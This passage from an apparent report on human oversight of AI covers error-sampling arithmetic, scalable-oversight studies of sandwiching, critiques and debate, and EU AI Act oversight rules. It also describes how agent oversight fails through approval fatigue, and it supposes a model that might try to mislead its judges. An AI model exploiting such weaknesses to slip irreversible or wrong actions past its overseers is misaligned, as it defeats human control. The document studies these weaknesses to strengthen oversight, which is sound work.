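Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a doctor checks 100 of them. If the doctor catches 44% of errors, as the EduPanel experts did with teaching videos, the chance of finding at least one is about 36%. If the doctor catches 80%, the chance is about 55%. Even a perfect reviewer would have only a 63% chance, because many samples of 100 would contain no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the doctor would need to check about 680 prescriptions when catching 44% of errors, or about 370 when catching 80%, so better training could greatly reduce the amount of checking needed.

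A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when reviewers miss errors. If doctors who catch 44% of errors found none in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6.7%, since at that rate they would have a 5% chance of finding none. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, the figure would be 1.4%. Utah's doctors may catch far more or far fewer errors than the EduPanel experts, so these figures are not estimates for Utah.

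The formula also assumes that the reviewer picks outputs at random and that one error does not make another more likely. Real errors often cluster. If an update made the AI misjudge acne on dark skin, a random sample from a mostly white population could easily miss the problem. A clinic could add a second sample of the cases it most worries about, but it would have to keep those results separate, because combining them with the random sample would exaggerate the overall error rate.

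### When review makes things worse

False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. If a doctor had the same 10% false-alarm rate as the EduPanel experts and checked 100 prescriptions with a 1% error rate, she would flag about ten good prescriptions and, on average, fewer than one bad prescription. Whether her review helps depends on what happens to the good prescriptions she flags.

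Let F be the false-alarm rate, r the chance that the reviewer fixes an error after catching it, and s the chance that the reviewer spoils a right answer after wrongly flagging it. Out of all the AI's outputs, review then turns a share eHr from wrong to right, and a share (1 − e)Fs from right to wrong. It improves the number of right answers if:

eHr > (1 − e)Fs

With H = 0.44 and F = 0.10 as before, if the reviewer is as likely to spoil a right answer they flag as to fix a wrong one (r = s), review helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. If the reviewer fixes 80% of the errors they catch and spoils only 10% of the right answers they flag, the break-even error rate falls to about 2.8%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 outputs.

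| AI's error rate | Chance of fixing a caught error | Chance of spoiling a flagged right answer | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80% | 80% | 28 | 74 |
| 8% | 80% | 10% | 28 | 9 |
| 1% | 80% | 80% | 4 | 79 |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 4 | 10 |

This calculation is only an illustration. H and F come from 12 people judging teaching videos, the values of r and s are invented, and both rates would probably fall as errors became rarer. It also ignores the reviewer's time and treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving an error in place did ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, the break-even point with r = s would be about 2.2% instead of 18.5%.

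Still, it suggests that courses should teach what to do after a flag. In this example, raising the catch rate from 44% to 80% with r = s would lower the break-even point only to about 11%, while handling flags well would lower it much further. A reviewer who suspects an error can open the source, repeat the calculation or ask the patient another question, and then leave the AI's answer alone if the check finds nothing wrong. Few published courses seem to have students practice that last step.

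A reviewer could also pass flagged outputs to a colleague. Suppose the colleague has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, and the pair change an answer only when both object. They would fix fewer errors than one reviewer alone, but the break-even point would be about 4.9% if their mistakes were unrelated and they always corrected the real errors they agreed on. In practice, colleagues with the same training probably miss many of the same things, so the benefit would be smaller.

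### Testing people on work beyond their ability

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, a reviewer may not be able to settle every doubt by looking harder if the AI is better at the task than they are. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI that produces too much work, or work too advanced, for people to check unaided. These methods are hard to test because nobody can tell whether one worked without knowing which answers are right.

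Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the AI does better than non-experts, but whose results experts can still judge. Non-experts supervise the AI with its help but without the experts', and the experts then score the results. For example, people with no medical training might judge an AI's diagnoses with the AI's help, and doctors would then mark their judgements. If the non-experts did nearly as well as doctors, the same method might later help doctors supervise an AI that was better at diagnosis than they were.

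An early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022) looked promising because people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can improve accuracy without requiring anyone to recognise a bad answer, but it works less well as models come to know everything their users know. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, although they may have talked longer about the harder questions.

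Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people recruited online difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before questioning it freely, while the others only questioned it. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Since GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, a small loss on the questions it got right could have cancelled out the gain. We would expect this pattern if the arguments mostly made people more suspicious of GPT-4.

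In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Courses that teach students to verify answers by looking things up could have the same effect, because people can search for support instead of testing the claim. But the participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and a lawyer checking a legal answer is more likely to know which source would settle the question.

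### Critiques and debate

A simple form of help is a critique, in which a second AI looks for faults in the first one's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the critics also invented problems. Critiques could be especially useful for catching omissions. A lawyer reading a lease summary may not think to ask whether it leaves out a clause about partitions. If a critic mentions the clause, the lawyer only has to check the lease.

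Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming and logic problems with AI models as judges, so their results may not apply to people. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping it from approving wrong answers. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, judges did less checking once they had a critique to read. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. If people respond the same way, professionals should learn to check a critique's claims rather than treat it as a second opinion to average with the first.

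In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. If exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, the AI with the right answer should usually win. Researchers often compare debate with a setup in which a single AI advises the judge and must argue for an assigned answer, which is right about half the time.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, of whom half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, questioned GPT-4o advisers that cited sources, and then judged the claims again.

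*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 non-experts answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

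| Study | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with several judges and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, people improved after a debate but not after hearing from one adviser. This is evidence for debate, but the final scores are low. Carro and colleagues' judges reached only 57.6% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. The judges began below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken general belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could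 easily be due to chance.

People in the second study would have done better to ask a good model and believe its answer. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, was right 84.8% of the time before it read any debate. But debate is meant for situations in which nobody knows whether the model can be trusted, including ones in which it might be trying to mislead, and simply believing it would fail badly there. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time after a single adviser argued against it.

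Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, so a professional who used debate on 100 outputs would need more than 18 hours. Debate could help with a few important or doubtful outputs, but using it on every output would make the volume problem worse.

### What trained professionals could add

None of these human experiments tested professionals judging AI in their own field. Professionals might do considerably better, because Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that much of the early success came from people knowing things the model did not. Professionals can also get evidence that neither side of a debate has. For example, two AIs debating whether a patient should take aspirin might not know about an unrecorded stent, but a doctor could ask the patient. However, professionals may also start with firm opinions, and some would probably ignore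 a good argument, as the dermatologists in the skin-lesion experiment often ignored good advice.

Professionals also supply the reference answers these tests need. In sandwiching, they mark the non-experts' judgements, and in a course with planted errors, they decide what counts as an error. This works less well as AI overtakes them. All 12 EduPanel experts accepted a mistake about DNA replication that the AI caught, so grading the AI against their consensus would have counted its correct answer as wrong. In some fields, a later result such as a biopsy or load test can provide a better answer, though someone still has to arrange the biopsy and interpret it.

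Auditing samples may be the most practical role for trained professionals. A hospital could measure its doctors' catch rates and false-alarm rates on finished cases, then give the best performers protected time to check the weekly sample and resolve cases that others flag. This would use scarce skill where it matters most, but the other doctors would get less practice, so the hospital would need to rotate the job or train people in other ways.

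### Do AI agents push people out of the loop?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's agents weaken the human oversight they depend on.

Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or making payments. Checking the finished work is too late to prevent these, so someone has to follow the agent while it runs. But an agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than a person can read them. The overseer is often also the user, who is trying to get their own job done and has to keep approving the agent's next step. People get used to clicking "yes", which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the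 agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests, and they get less practice at the work itself. If developers then train new models on these careless approvals, the models could learn that bad actions are acceptable.

The first part of this argument is convincing. Reviewers in the study by He and colleagues mostly responded to the extra work by approving more of it without comment, which is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues would predict. The claim about lost skill is less certain, because the evidence on experienced professionals is mixed and much of the other evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from users' descriptions of their own behaviour. The training loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has measured it yet.

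Gaube and colleagues offer a partial answer. No one person has to watch everything, because different layers of oversight can share the work, with specialists taking the borderline cases. They also insist that an organisation explicitly give people the job, train them for it and let them intervene. Otherwise, the organisation creates an illusion of control, in which overseers take the blame for harm they could not have prevented.

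Organisations can also ask people for fewer decisions. An agent could work on a copy of the files and need approval only before doing something irreversible, so that its user made five decisions a day instead of 200. The user would have more time for each decision and less reason to approve it without checking. This depends on someone correctly listing the dangerous actions in advance, which is difficult when an agent can combine harmless steps in a harmful way.

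Mitchell and colleagues want to improve oversight rather than abandon it. They recommend deliberate pauses, displays that help people catch up with what the agent has done, training in recognising fatigue, job rotation, and regular work that maintains people's skills. These measures seem reasonable, but they mostly address workload and attention. If an agent's plan is too advanced for its overseer to judge, a pause will not help much unless the overseer also has a good critic or a more knowledgeable colleague.

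### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act deals with overseers' competence in three articles. Article 4 used to require organisations that develop or use AI systems of any kind to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It adds that organisations do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. Its stated reason for the change is that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

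Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Many professional uses of AI probably fall outside both articles. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot, for instance, is probably not using a high-risk system, so only the weaker Article 4 would apply.

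The Omnibus delayed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 without rewriting them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other safety laws give at least equal protection.

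None of the three articles requires anyone to test whether an overseer can detect errors. Article 26 requires competence but sets no catch rate or false-alarm rate, so an employer might try to comply with a certificate from a course that never measured either. The Omnibus directs the European AI Board, which advises on the Act, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy, and those could include a practical test. The Act comes closest to requiring a test in its rule on remote biometric identification, which generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but doesn't require anyone to measure how accurate either person is.
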